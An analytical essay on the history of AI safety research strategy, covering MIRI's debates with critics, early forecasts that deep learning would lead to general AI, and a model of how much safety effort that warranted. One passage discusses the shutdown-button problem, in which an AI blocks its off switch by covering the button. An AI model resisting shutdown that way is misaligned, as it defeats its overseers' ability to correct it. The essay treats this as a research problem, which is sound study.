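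Transparency was also the topic on which the participants came closest to agreeing about what divided them. Yudkowsky said that if safe AI turned out to be much easier than he expected, it would be because people could understand an AI's internals more easily than he thought. Amodei called this the "linchpin" of the debate. According to Yudkowsky, AI researchers had always looked first for algorithms that worked, then tried to understand them, and if that proved hard, gave up and used them anyway.

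Deep learning has largely followed this pattern. Someone who expected this had a good reason to assign at least one researcher to study how neural networks work inside, even without believing that they would lead to general AI. Yudkowsky answered that extra effort on transparency would be enough only if AI happened to be easy to make transparent. This is a reasonable argument against relying on such research, but it gives little reason not to try it.

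Nobody at the meeting gave a probability or a date for neural networks leading to general AI. Yudkowsky mentioned 30 years several times when speaking loosely about the future, and talked of an extra 50 years for designs he considered especially hard.

### A race that MIRI was unlikely to win

Karnofsky's main objection was that the hard problems of AI safety would become much easier once researchers had better AI to experiment on, so trying to solve them by pure theory in 2013 seemed strange to him. In MIRI's summary of the disagreements, Yudkowsky replied that AI might develop too fast for researchers to use these better tools. Karnofsky's objection did not depend on which method would succeed. On this point he was arguing for patience, which is almost the reverse of the complaint that the field was slow.

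His other advice was closer to that complaint. He thought the problem was too big for Yudkowsky and a hand-picked team and needed a large academic field like string theory. He wanted MIRI to spend more time with Steinhardt's colleagues and others who worked on AI. Yudkowsky doubted that this would succeed, partly because the Foresight Institute, which promoted nanotechnology, had tried to engage academics and failed. He also couldn't see how everyone could learn to build a safe AI without someone building an unsafe one first.

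Muehlhauser himself raised the most obvious difficulty, which was how a nonprofit team could build a safe AI before the rest of the world built general AI. He called this "a very common objection and quite a reasonable one". Yudkowsky said he didn't really think in those terms and preferred to look at the problem and try to get resources for it. The objection is one of the best arguments against MIRI's strategy, and people were evidently making it often in 2013.

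The meeting also cleared up a misunderstanding about the Löbian obstacle. Steinhardt had assumed that MIRI thought AI researchers would have to overcome it. Yudkowsky explained that he valued it because it was precise enough for mathematicians to work on. He thought it would probably be irrelevant to real AI, and that working on it might not even teach anything about how systems reason about themselves, though he hoped for better. So the obstacle's irrelevance to neural networks does not refute anything Yudkowsky predicted in 2013.

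He proposed another problem that has lasted better. An AI wants to build the tallest possible stack of blocks, and its programmers can switch it off with a button. They must design it so that it would not interfere with the button, even after rewriting its own code. Steinhardt suggested requiring the AI to stop whenever the button's signal arrived. Yudkowsky pointed out that it could meet this requirement by putting a hand over the button, so that the signal never came. Steinhardt agreed, but thought researchers would have to solve several other problems first.

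### Steinhardt's advice in January 2014

Steinhardt talked to Muehlhauser again three months later, and MIRI (2014) published a paraphrased record of that conversation too. Steinhardt said that decision theory, one of MIRI's main subjects, was unlikely to be relevant. He advised MIRI to present AI safety as a way to prevent unacceptable software errors in increasingly autonomous systems. He also thought that starting from existing systems and working up to more complex ones was more productive than speculating about what general AI would look like.

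When Muehlhauser asked Steinhardt which problems he would encourage people to work on, Steinhardt suggested translating what people want from a system into formal requirements, and finding more flexible ways to verify that a program meets them. He also mentioned moral philosophy. He and Muehlhauser thought that program synthesis, in which a computer writes a program to meet a formal specification, might be more useful than decision theory. Muehlhauser imagined an AI whose small central program had been rigorously verified, while its vision and movement used whatever methods worked.

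Steinhardt barely mentioned deep learning in this advice, even though he had known in October how popular neural networks were. He came closest when he agreed that better tools for interpreting learned systems would help, and gave the example of autoencoders, the kind of compressing network that Hinton had demonstrated in 2007. If MIRI had followed all of Steinhardt's advice, it would mostly have moved into software verification, and people might now be questioning that choice instead.

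His general approach was better than his list of topics. By 2016 he had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. A researcher who starts from existing systems will end up studying neural networks once they are the leading systems, whether or not he predicted this.

Steinhardt's advice did not depend on general AI being close. He thought it very unlikely within ten years, and said he would choose much the same problems whether it was 20 years away or 100. Muehlhauser strongly disagreed, arguing that someone who expected AI in 150 years might do better to work on biological threats.

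### Dewey's case against MIRI's research

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a grant in 2016 despite what it called strong reservations about the research. Dewey explained those reservations the following year in his review of "highly reliable agent design", MIRI's name for the central part of agent foundations. In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, Rice and Manheim (2022) described highly reliable agent design as one of the most controversial and ambitious approaches to AI safety.

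MIRI studied how an agent should learn about a world that it is part of, how it should decide when other agents can predict its choices, how it should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has no time to prove, and how it can trust a more powerful successor. MIRI hoped to combine the answers into a complete description of an ideal agent, leaving aside how much computing power the agent would need.

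Dewey and his colleagues spent more than 100 hours trying to set out detailed arguments for this work, but found none that seemed both convincing and faithful to MIRI's views. He fell back on a simple version, in which advanced AI will have a huge effect on the world and people may at some point no longer be able to correct it. If its designers lack a satisfying account of how an AI should reason, they will make many mistakes. Even small mistakes could be catastrophic, so researchers should develop that account first.

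Dewey agreed with much of this, including that people should be very worried about any advanced AI if they had no description of what it was doing that made them confident it was safe. But he doubted that MIRI's kind of description would help. He had found no case of anyone using a complete mathematical theory of this kind to explain or fix a real AI system. The best-known such theory was AIXI, which defines an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that it inspired them, but he considered that a much weaker benefit than the one MIRI claimed.

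Dewey was also struck by how few AI researchers supported the work. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors, a graduate student and its own technical advisers to review five of MIRI's papers. Their reviews suggested that the research would do little to reduce risk compared with other technical work. Dewey knew that a good idea can fail to attract supporters. He thought MIRI's decision theory was an important advance in philosophy, although few philosophers had taken it up. But a few who had studied it seriously had persuaded him of its value, and he knew of no AI researchers who had done the same for the rest of the work. Researchers at Stuart Russell's Berkeley centre were, however, working on other problems MIRI had promoted, including how to build an AI that lets people correct it.

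The review gave rough probabilities, two of them with question marks.

| Claim | Dewey's estimate |
|---|---|
| MIRI's theory will be applicable to advanced AI | 25% |
| If the theory matures and there is little other safety research, it will significantly help people build safe AI | 20% |
| Other safety research, especially on learning from people, is more promising | 75% |
| The theory will significantly help even with a reasonable amount of other safety research | 10% |

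He thought the last figure was the one that mattered for decisions. Dewey said he would think better of MIRI's research if learning from people ran into serious problems, so the theory was most likely to help when the alternative had failed. For that reason, the estimates can't simply be multiplied. The 20 percent would fall to 5 only if other research had a 75 percent chance of making MIRI's theory unnecessary whether or not the theory worked. He also thought it would be wrong to give MIRI only a 1 percent chance of being closer to the truth than he was, because he respected its staff's judgement.

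The review's argument depended partly on a forecast about which methods advanced AI would use. Dewey wrote that if advanced AI came soon, it would be more likely to resemble the machine learning of 2017, which would make MIRI's theory less likely to apply. Much of his 25 percent came from the possibility that advanced AI would look very different. Someone who has seen neural networks' progress since then should probably choose a lower number, but Dewey had already got down to 10 percent without that knowledge.

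### The alternative he preferred

Dewey favoured training AI to reason as people do, an idea he took mainly from Christiano. The system would learn from examples of human reasoning and from people's approval or disapproval. It could reach a very harmful decision only through a series of steps that people had endorsed. It would also learn to recognise unfamiliar situations and consult people before acting in them.

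Christiano argued that even a vague understanding of what people want would be enough for such a system to realise that they don't want it to kill them, and that it should ask when unsure. He pictured the right interpretation of human wishes at the centre of a huge crater of "good enough" ones. A system that landed anywhere in the crater would keep asking questions and gradually move towards the centre.

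Dewey said he would be very surprised if this kind of learning turned out not to be useful for early advanced AI. That was a good forecast, since training on human ratings is now routine. But he expected safety to come from humans approving the reasoning itself, and training on answers that a computer can check may reward a correct answer even if no one approved the steps. Dewey also admitted that his arguments were loose and that systems much more powerful than people might be harder to make safe this way.

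He thought MIRI was about the right size and was ambivalent about paying for it to grow. He expected most of the value of Open Philanthropy's funding to come from producing people who understood both machine learning and the risks of AI, and he thought other safety research would do more of this than MIRI's. But he also thought few other funders would support MIRI's theoretical work if Open Philanthropy did not.

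The LessWrong post *Daniel Dewey on MIRI's Highly Reliable Agent Design Work*, which linked to the review, included a similar argument for funding MIRI, that the field should cover the range of reasonable assumptions and MIRI was exploring a combination that no other group was. This is a good argument for keeping some people on agent foundations in 2017, when other groups were already studying machine learning. It was an equally good argument for hiring one or two people to study neural networks in 2013, when MIRI had nobody working on them full time.

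### How MIRI replied

Soares, MIRI's executive director, thought Dewey had summarised the case fairly well, but wanted to change the part about small mistakes. He had in mind early design choices that seem minor but are very hard to undo. The designers of the C programming language, for example, made a choice in the early 1970s about how to mark the end of a piece of text, and it was still causing security flaws decades later. Soares did not think the code for general AI had to be free of bugs or proven safe. He expected that a careful team, if it failed, would most likely either be unable to build general AI at all, or see that its system had the wrong goals and be unable to fix it in a reasonable time.

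He also defended the value of theory. He thought AIXI had had little influence because it combined ideas that researchers were already using, and he preferred to compare MIRI's research to the work of Shannon, Turing and Bayes. Dewey asked which specific failures the research would prevent. Soares listed several general dangers, including a system whose goal seems right while the system is weak but turns out to be wrong once it is powerful, as in the smiling faces example. He said there was usually no simple link between a mathematical problem and a kind of failure, because MIRI expected a better understanding of AI to help with many kinds. Dewey said he would think about it further.

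Bensinger thought the real disagreement was about Christiano's approach. Christiano, whom he quoted, gave it about an even chance of working and believed MIRI considered it obviously hopeless. Christiano wanted researchers to try the easier approaches thoroughly before turning to very hard ones. Bensinger replied that most of the supposedly easier approaches looked harder to MIRI than its own. Neither Bensinger nor Soares defended MIRI's research by predicting that deep learning would stall, which is consistent with Bensinger's later account of MIRI's bet.

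Dai worried that Christiano's approach looked better only because fewer people had tried to find fault with it. He estimated that MIRI's approach had received at least ten times as much online discussion. Christiano answered that his ideas were easier to criticise because they were more concrete, and that many of their problems would also arise for MIRI. Both points are fair. New research often looks more promising than old research because nobody has yet found its flaws, and safety work on neural networks would have had the same advantage in 2013.

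Another commenter questioned Open Philanthropy's choice of technical advisers for its 2016 MIRI grant. The four advisers, Christiano, Steinhardt, Olah and Amodei, all either had a background in machine learning or favoured an approach to safety based on it. Someone who defended the choice said nobody outside MIRI knew its work better than Christiano. The defender was also "pretty critical of deep learning", so not everyone who doubted MIRI's research had faith in neural networks.

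MIRI's side said it had not talked much with Olah, Amodei or Steinhardt about the reasoning behind its research. This excuse is surprising because Amodei and Steinhardt had spent much of a day discussing MIRI's strategy in 2013. A critic quoted in *All of So8res's Comments + Replies*, a collection from Soares's forum account, found it hard to imagine a fairer review and thought it more likely that MIRI was working on the wrong problems or not doing enough good research.

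### Objections that did not need a forecast

If neural networks had stalled in 2018 and some other statistical method had taken over, most of these criticisms would be just as strong. That includes Steinhardt's doubts about decision theory, Karnofsky's view that the problem was too big for one small team, and Dewey's point that nobody had yet used a theory like MIRI's to fix a real system. Only the parts of Dewey's argument that assumed advanced AI would resemble the systems of 2017 would be weaker. The critics were therefore objecting to more than MIRI missing deep learning, and they did so without knowing the outcome.

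MIRI's choice rested on a judgment about safety as well as a forecast about deep learning. Muehlhauser could think that machine learning was part of the fastest route and still prefer another one, because he didn't believe the fastest route was safe. A critic therefore has to show that neural networks succeeded and also argue, as Dewey did, that safety work on them was more likely to succeed than MIRI's attempt to find something better.

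The two documents are not independent evidence, because Steinhardt and Amodei took part in the 2013 meeting and later advised Open Philanthropy. Dewey said that the advisers' opinion was probably his most important evidence about how AI researchers saw MIRI's work. Karnofsky had also arranged the meeting with people who already disagreed with MIRI. Neither document can therefore show what share of informed people agreed with the critics, or whether MIRI would have achieved more by taking their advice. In 2020, *Plausible cases for HRAD work*, a summary of the debate over MIRI's research, reported that it was still unclear what the two sides disagreed about.

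Hindsight can also affect which documents are chosen. Amodei later co-founded Anthropic, so his early doubts about MIRI are more likely to interest a reader today than those of a critic who left the field. A different outcome would also make different passages stand out. In a history quoted in *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, Ngo argues that the field gave up some clarity about general AI to conform to the way of thinking in machine learning. Readers who come to agree with him may find Dai's warning about untested ideas more impressive than anything in Dewey's review.

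## The people who backed deep learning early

Dewey, Steinhardt and Karnofsky criticised MIRI without predicting that deep learning would become the dominant approach. Other people did predict this, or something close to it, and critics of the safety field often cite them as evidence that it was foreseeable. They most often cite Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, Dario Amodei, Jan Leike and Gwern Branwen. Some of these forecasts are known only from people's memories, and anyone who looks for forecasters after the event will always find a few who were right.

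| Forecaster | Forecast | Evidence for it today |
|---|---|---|
| Legg | 2009: human-level AI, most likely in 2025 | His own dated post, which another blog reported that month |
| Amodei | About 2018: computing power and a few other basic inputs matter far more than clever methods | His and Ngo's recollections of a document he never released |
| Leike | 2019: general AI in about six years | Ngo's recollection of a talk |
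| Branwen | 2020: very large networks may be enough for general AI | A public essay, which Branwen has edited since |

Of these four people, only Legg made his forecast before AlexNet, so he is the only one a critic can cite to argue that the field should have turned to deep learning in 2012 because others had seen it coming.

### What Legg expected in 2009

Legg had written a doctoral thesis on superintelligent machines and was working among neuroscientists in London. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, his review of predictions at the end of 2009, he wrote that for the past ten years he had expected roughly human-level AI in 2025. He now gave 2025 as the most likely year, 2028 as the average, and a 90 percent chance that it would arrive between 2018 and 2036. Al Fin (2009), in *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI*, repeated these figures the same month, so Legg cannot have changed them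 later.

On 31 December 2011, Legg said his forecast was unchanged. But in an interview from about that time, he said he was 90 percent sure that human-level AI would arrive by 2050. Two years earlier, he had been about 95 percent sure it would arrive by 2036, assuming his range left equal chances of an earlier or later date. The late end of his forecast was evidently less settled than he suggested.

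His first reason was computing power. The fastest computers had improved exponentially for 50 years, and he thought hardware would soon stop being the obstacle. His second reason was neuroscience, which he hoped would help supply the algorithms. The brain seemed to learn from rewards by a method that AI researchers already used, and leading experts told him they would understand that system within ten years. The cortex was harder, but he guessed that machine learning would produce something to fill its role by about 2020. He listed four candidates: deep belief networks, temporal graphical models, liquid computation models and slow feature analysis. Only the first belongs to deep learning, and today's leading systems use none of them.

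*Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) describes a talk Legg had given in London two days earlier, on Halloween. His main example of progress was a program based on AIXI's ideal agent, which had learned to play noughts and crosses and a simple version of Pac-Man. Legg expected that by the early 2020s many groups would be working on brain-like designs and nobody would have a practical theory of how to make the result safe, and the second prediction proved more accurate than the first.

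A reader who trusted Legg completely in 2009 would therefore have studied neuroscience and reinforcement learning at least as much as deep networks, but would still have been much better prepared than someone who studied only logic.

In the comments, Carl Shulman asked how Legg could be 90 percent sure of an 18-year window when equally capable people disagreed, and gave the example of Josh Tenenbaum, an expert in both AI and neuroscience. (Tenenbaum later co-wrote the paper that used *Frostbite* to argue that deep learning was missing something.) Legg replied that the few people he knew who followed all the relevant subjects had roughly similar estimates, though he admitted they were probably a biased sample. Shulman's objection was a good one, because someone who could not tell which expert was right had reason to take Legg's estimate seriously but not to be 90 percent sure of it.

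In an August 2009 post, quoted in *2009 Shane Legg funding safe AGI*, Legg also criticised the Singularity Institute for "betting on one horse, and a highly constrained horse at that". He wanted it to act like a venture capital company, backing several promising teams and dropping those that made no progress. This advice came three years before AlexNet and did not require the institute to know which method would win.

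### Amodei's document and Leike's talk

Amodei described his document, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026). As he remembers it, the document said that clever new techniques matter little and about seven things matter a lot. Four were the amount of computing power, the amount of data, the quality and breadth of the data, and the length of training. The fifth was an objective that a system can keep improving at as it grows, such as predicting text or reaching a goal. The last two concerned keeping the calculations numerically stable.

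Amodei dated the document to 2017, but he also said that GPT-1 had just come out. GPT-1 was released in June 2018, so Ngo's date of about 2018 is more likely. The one-year difference hardly matters, but without the text, outsiders can't check how much of the list has changed in Amodei's memory. The closest dated record is his 2017 conversation with Open Philanthropy, in which he mentioned scaling but gave no probability.

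He told Patel that in 2019 he thought the chance that scaling would work was perhaps 50 percent, which he considered much higher than anyone else's estimate. So by his own account, he thought scaling might well fail, even though he was one of the best-informed believers in it.

Leike's forecast has even less support. In *What just happened?*, Ngo recalls a 2019 presentation in which Leike told DeepMind's safety team that general AI was about six years away. Ngo's impression was that almost nobody else at the company except Legg was sympathetic to this view. He adds that Amodei and Leike were right that progress would be faster than almost anyone thought, but wrong about the date, since both expected general AI to exist by now. Ngo's account is more believable because it includes this kind of error, which people tend to overlook in hindsight.

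### Branwen after GPT-3

Gwern Branwen made the fullest public case for scale in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). OpenAI had announced GPT-3 that May. The model had 175 billion weights, 117 times as many as GPT-2, and could learn a new task, such as unscrambling anagrams, from a few examples in the prompt.

Branwen thought that size and varied data had produced this ability. A small network can lower its error by memorising answers or using shortcuts. But the internet contains too many sums for a network to memorise them all, so with enough training, the simplest way to predict the answers is to do the arithmetic. Similarly, when a network is trained on thousands of slightly different tasks, learning how to learn may be easier than storing each one. GPT-3's error had also kept falling with size at the rate OpenAI's researchers had forecast. Training it cost roughly $5 million, so companies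 could afford to train networks a hundred times larger.

This was a good argument, but Branwen made it after seeing GPT-3 and admitted to being surprised. Several other large models had made it seem that the gains were fading, and Branwen had expected that by 100 billion weights it might be hard to justify going further. An undated essay, *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, describes Branwen watching deep learning since AlexNet and growing uneasy as it spread from field to field. That is a recollection, and unease is weaker than a forecast.

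Branwen also misjudged how people would react to GPT-3, writing in the 2020 essay that it was unlikely many organisations would change their approach to research, let alone start an "arms race". Within three years the largest technology companies were racing to build language models. The essay now links to work published long after 2020, so anyone who wants its original wording needs an archived copy.

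### How many people would be right by chance

Suppose 100 informed people each back one of ten approaches to general AI, chosen at random. About ten will have backed the winner, whichever approach wins. Each of the ten can point to a dated document and perhaps some plausible reasons. Journalists will ask them how they knew, but will interview few of the other 90. The ten would exist even if nobody could have foreseen the result, so finding them does not prove that anyone could.

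Now suppose that five of the 100 are experts who can tell which approach will win, while the other 95 guess. The winner's backers will include the five experts and nine or ten lucky guessers, so a given backer has only about a one-in-three chance of being an expert. Suppose each backer also made a second prediction, which experts always get right and guessers get right one time in three. All five experts but only about three of the guessers would be right both times, so someone who was right both times has about a 60 percent chance of being an expert.

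The real numbers were probably less favourable than one in ten. In Müller and Bostrom's poll, about two in five respondents ticked neural networks. The opinion that larger networks would be nearly enough was much rarer, so it is the one worth testing.

### Signs of more than luck

Amodei's reasons came from repeated experiments. In an earlier conversation with Patel, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough* (2023), he said that AlexNet had drawn him into AI from another field. In 2014 he joined a group at the Chinese company Baidu that had plenty of data and processors and was trying to build the best possible speech recogniser. The system improved very consistently as he added layers, data and training time. At first he assumed this pattern was specific to speech. By 2017 he had seen it in other tasks, including the video game *Dota* and robotics,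 which many people considered a counterexample.

He called his start "beginner's luck", and said that his obsession with scale "may just have been random". He only had to make a system work, while university researchers had to invent something new to build their careers. He was lucky to be in a position to see the evidence. But testing the pattern in one area after another was a sensible way to find out if it was general, and a safety researcher with the same equipment could have done it. By December 2017, anyone could read about such evidence without having the equipment, because Baidu researchers had published similar regularities for translation, language modelling, images and speech.

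The best prediction any of the four made was about GPT-3. In January 2020, Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI published formulas for how a language model's error falls as its size, data and computing power grow. GPT-3 was far larger than the models they had used to fit the formulas, and its error fell about as predicted. A guess would have been very unlikely to be that accurate. But the formulas cover average error, and Amodei told Patel that it is much harder to predict when a model will learn a particular skill, such as arithmetic or programming.

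Legg's shorter-term predictions were near misses. He expected the fastest supercomputer to reach 10^18 operations a second by 2020. The fastest machine that year reached a little under half that speed, and another passed 10^18 in 2022. In 2011 he predicted that within eight years someone would build an impressive "proto-AGI", a single system that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language. By the end of 2019 separate networks had rudimentary versions of these abilities, but nobody had combined them. DeepMind's Gato, released in 2022, used one network to play video games, describe pictures and control a robot arm, but it could not process sound.

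Legg's main forecast is still unresolved. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he gives even odds that by 2028 an AI will be able to do the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. He has kept almost the same date since 2009. If he is right, that would be an extraordinary success, but people also stick to dates out of stubbornness.

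Amodei told Patel in 2023 that he had been right about some things but wrong about most of his theoretical pictures of the future. In 2020, he wondered whether adding reinforcement learning might work better than making language models much bigger, and he was surprised by how much more progress came from size alone. His company, Anthropic, has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. This forecast is a better test of his foresight than the unreleased document because it is public and has a date. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* puts the chance of this at about 6 percent.

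Some of the four also acted on their beliefs when doing so was risky. Legg wrote in 2009 that most researchers he knew who worked on general AI didn't mention it in their papers for fear of seeming like cranks. He published his forecasts under his own name and then started a company. Amodei led the costly effort to train GPT-3. Both men have done very well out of these decisions, which makes it easy to forget that they could have failed.

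### Confident bets that lost

Other people took similar risks for methods that have not led to general AI. In July 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram, whose team had simulated a small piece of rat cortex, said that an artificial human brain was possible within ten years. Like Legg, he relied on the growth in computing power. In 2013 the European Union chose his Human Brain Project as one of its largest research programmes. The project ended in 2023 without simulating a human brain. More cautious supporters of brain emulation have not been proved wrong, and one model of brain emulation in Epoch AI's comparison of forecasts has a median date of 2064.

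Jeff Hawkins, who had made his name with handheld computers, argued in his 2004 book *On Intelligence* that the cortex works by storing sequences and predicting what comes next. In 2005 he founded a company, Numenta, to build software on this principle. Legg recommended the book to beginners in 2009, although he found little in it original. Numenta's models have had far less practical success than deep networks, but Hawkins was right that a system can learn a great deal by predicting what comes next, which is how GPT-2 and its successors learned.

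Ben Goertzel preferred to design the parts of a mind by hand. In December 2012, days after Markoff's front-page article on deep learning, he wrote that he and his colleagues meant to turn their OpenCog system into a general AI at the human level and beyond, though he set no date for reaching human level. OpenCog stored ideas as networks of labelled links. They were using it to control characters in video games and planned to put it in humanoid robots the following year. His general approach was respectable, because designs that combine several mental faculties had slightly more support than neural networks in Müller and Bostrom's poll.

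These three backed their forecasts with reasons, money and years of work, just as Legg and Amodei did. Willingness to make sacrifices is therefore evidence that a forecaster is sincere, but not that the forecaster is right. Success on several unrelated tasks was a better guide, and it had distinguished deep learning from Watson. By late 2012 it would also have favoured deep learning over OpenCog, but would not have shown that deep learning could lead to general AI.

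### The right method and an uncertain date

People who agreed about deep learning could still disagree by decades about when it would produce general AI. In September 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, shared *Draft report on AI timelines*, which became known as the "biological anchors" forecast. Like Karnofsky's 2016 forecast, it concerned transformative AI. Cotra warned that its numbers were still very much in flux.

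Cotra first estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020. For comparison, GPT-3 had taken about 10^23 operations. She based her estimate on a weighted set of comparisons with biology, ranging from what a human brain computes to what all animal brains have computed over evolution. She then projected how fast "effective" computation would grow as companies spent more, chips became cheaper and algorithms got more out of each operation. Her forecast was the date when effective computation would reach the amount required.

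*Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* gives Cotra's median as 2050, with 2040 on aggressive assumptions and 2090 on conservative ones. She gave an 18 percent chance by 2036. Leike's talk a year earlier had implied a date of about 2025. In her *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her median to about 2040.

Scott Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, argues that nearly everything in Cotra's forecast was right except one number. She had assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30 percent more efficient each year, but the real figure was about 200 percent. Because of this and smaller errors in the same direction, effective computation grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the roughly 3.6-fold she had expected. Alexander says her model had to cover a range of twelve orders of magnitude, a factor of a trillion. Covering that range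 would take about 22 years at a steady 3.6-fold a year and about 12 years at 10.7-fold.

The mistake came from relying mainly on one study, which measured how much computation programs needed to match AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet. That amount had halved every 16 months, which meant efficiency had improved by nearly 70 percent a year. Cotra thought progress towards transformative AI would be slower than on such a narrow test, so she reduced the figure. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard problems, where many good ideas are still undiscovered, so even the unreduced figure would have been far too low.

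*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) replies that the method was at fault. Averaging several estimates helps only if each has some connection to the truth, and one of Cotra's depended mostly on the brains of nematode worms, which vastly outnumber other animals. A process that included such an estimate may have produced other bad ones. Alexander had already pointed out that the forecast barely changes if only the most plausible comparison is kept. That answers the complaint about worms, but his defence also relies on picking out the one number that needed correcting, which is easy once the answer is known. In 2020 a reader would have had many numbers to doubt, though Cotra helped by saying she had spent the least time on the one that turned out to need correcting.

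It is also too early to say that 2050 was wrong. Alexander compared Cotra's date with other forecasts made in 2026, most of which gave much earlier dates. But the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel still gave 2050 for a demanding definition of general AI that spring. Even people who follow the subject full time keep changing their minds about the date. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had moved one of his median dates from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. That date was for when an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software.

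## How large a response was warranted at each date

Comparing *p* × *b* with *a* can determine whether one more person should move to deep learning, but not how many should follow. As people move, the best problems in deep learning are taken, and the problems left behind in agent foundations become more attractive. A simple model can divide the whole field between the two areas at once. Nobody in 2012, 2016 or 2019 measured its inputs, so the model is only an illustration, but it shows which inputs matter.

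### A model of the response share

Let *s* be the response share, so that 1 − *s* goes to agent foundations. As before, *p* is the probability that deep learning leads to general AI, and *b* is the value of deep learning safety work if it does. Here *a* is the value of agent foundations if general AI comes from some other method. Suppose that each doubling of the effort in an area adds the same amount of good. The best response share is then the *s* that maximises

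*p* × *b* × ln(*s*) + (1 − *p*) × *a* × ln(1 − *s*),

where ln is the natural logarithm. At the best share, shifting a little effort either way gains nothing, so *pb*/*s* equals (1 − *p*)*a*/(1 − *s*). Solving for *s* gives

*s* = *pb* / (*pb* + (1 − *p*)*a*).

If the two kinds of work are equally valuable, *s* equals *p*. A 10 percent chance that deep learning leads to general AI then justifies putting a tenth of the field's effort into deep learning, or two people in a field of 20.

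The assumption about doublings has some theory behind it. In *Areas of endeavour*, Cotton-Barratt imagined a research area with many separate problems, some of which take a thousand times as much work as others. He supposed that the hard problems are no more useful to solve than the easy ones. If researchers start with the easiest, each doubling of effort solves roughly as many problems as the previous doubling. In one example, researchers worked in parallel on 100 problems, each 5 percent harder than the one before. When total effort rose from 200 units to 1,000, the return on further effort fell about fourfold, close to the fivefold drop that logarithmic returns imply.

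Without diminishing returns, the right response would be all or nothing. If the two kinds of work were equally valuable, a rise in *p* from 49 to 51 percent would justify moving the whole field from the other work to deep learning. Anyone who thinks the field had to either ignore neural networks or drop everything for them is assuming something like constant returns.

Cotton-Barratt warned that the logarithm can be a poor guide at the beginning of a field, and deep learning safety was at that stage in 2012. The formula never gives a share of zero, however small *p* is, because under a logarithm the first bit of effort counts as enormously productive. In reality the first person has to learn the subject and find a problem. One way to allow for this is to replace ln(*s*) with ln(1 + *n*/2), where *n* is the number of people working on deep learning, and to make the same change for agent foundations.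 In a field of 20, the best number of people on deep learning is then 24*p* − 2. For a *p* of 30 percent that is about five people, compared with six under the original formula. For 10 percent it is less than half a person, and below about 8 percent it is zero, so a firm sceptic could justify only watching.

### How the assumptions change the answer

The original formula is easier to work with, and the table applies it to a *p* of 30 percent.

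| Assumption | Warranted share |
|---|---|
| Both kinds of work are equally valuable | 30% |
| Early deep learning work is worth a quarter as much, because the networks are too weak to study | 10% |
| Both kinds of work are worth only a quarter of what people hoped | 30% |
| Agent foundations helps just as much if deep learning wins | 23% |
| Deep learning work keeps half its value if another method wins | 48% |
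| Returns do not diminish, and both kinds of work are equally valuable | 0% |

The 10 percent figure suits someone who agrees with Hendrycks and Woodside that hardly any technique from the late 2000s could still have been useful in 2022. But agent foundations should be discounted too, since Dewey gave only a 25 percent chance that MIRI's theory would apply to advanced AI at all. Even if general AI had come from a method other than neural networks, that method might have been just as unlike an ideal reasoner. Equal discounts cancel out, so anyone who defends the field's timing by pointing to the weakness of early networks also has to explain why early theory was more worth pursuing.

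MIRI hoped that its work on agent foundations would apply to any kind of AI. If it does, that work is useful whether or not deep learning becomes the dominant approach, and the share of the field worth moving to deep learning falls to 23 percent. Even complete certainty about deep learning would then justify moving only half the field.

The critic on MIRI's forum in 2015 similarly believed that practice with real systems is useful whichever method wins. If deep learning work keeps half its value when another method wins, the warranted share rises to 48 percent, and it is still 38 percent when *p* is only 10 percent. How well each kind of work carries over can therefore matter more than the forecast, but even now nobody has good evidence on how well either does.

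The value *b* also depends on how badly things would go without the work. In *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism* (Bergal 2019), Shah gave a 90 percent chance that AI systems would be safe without extra intervention, largely because he expected AI researchers to correct problems as they arose. Someone who agreed with him could expect deep learning to become the dominant approach to AI and still see limited value in moving more safety researchers to it.

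### Estimates for 2012, 2016 and 2019

Neural networks received about 9 percent of the ticks in Müller and Bostrom's poll. Some people who ticked them probably expected them to supply only part of a general AI, so 5 percent is a fair low estimate of *p* for 2012. The high estimate of 25 percent adds the ticks for hardware and data. For 2016, the range is 10 to 50 percent, because a careful person could have chosen any value in it depending on how they weighed Lake's doubts against the views of Karnofsky's advisers.

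In 2019, two safety researchers gave estimates in interviews with AI Impacts. In *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, Shah guessed that general AI had about an even chance of arriving within two decades, and a 30 to 40 percent chance of coming through essentially current techniques. In *Conversation with Adam Gleave*, Gleave gave a 10 to 20 percent chance that the technology behind general AI would differ only slightly from current techniques. He thought those techniques had serious problems with memory and used data inefficiently. Amodei remembers giving scaling about 50 percent that year. These guesses cover only methods that already existed. General AI could also come from neural networks with some large new idea added, so *p* should be somewhat higher, perhaps 20 to 70 percent.

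| Year | Low and high *p* (also the warranted share if values are equal) | Share if early deep learning work is worth a quarter as much | Share if agent foundations helps either way | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 5–25% | 1–8% | 5–20% | Close to zero |
| 2016 | 10–50% | 3–20% | 9–33% | Roughly 14–30% |
| 2019 | 20–70% | 6–37% | 17–41% | Probably more than half of published technical work |

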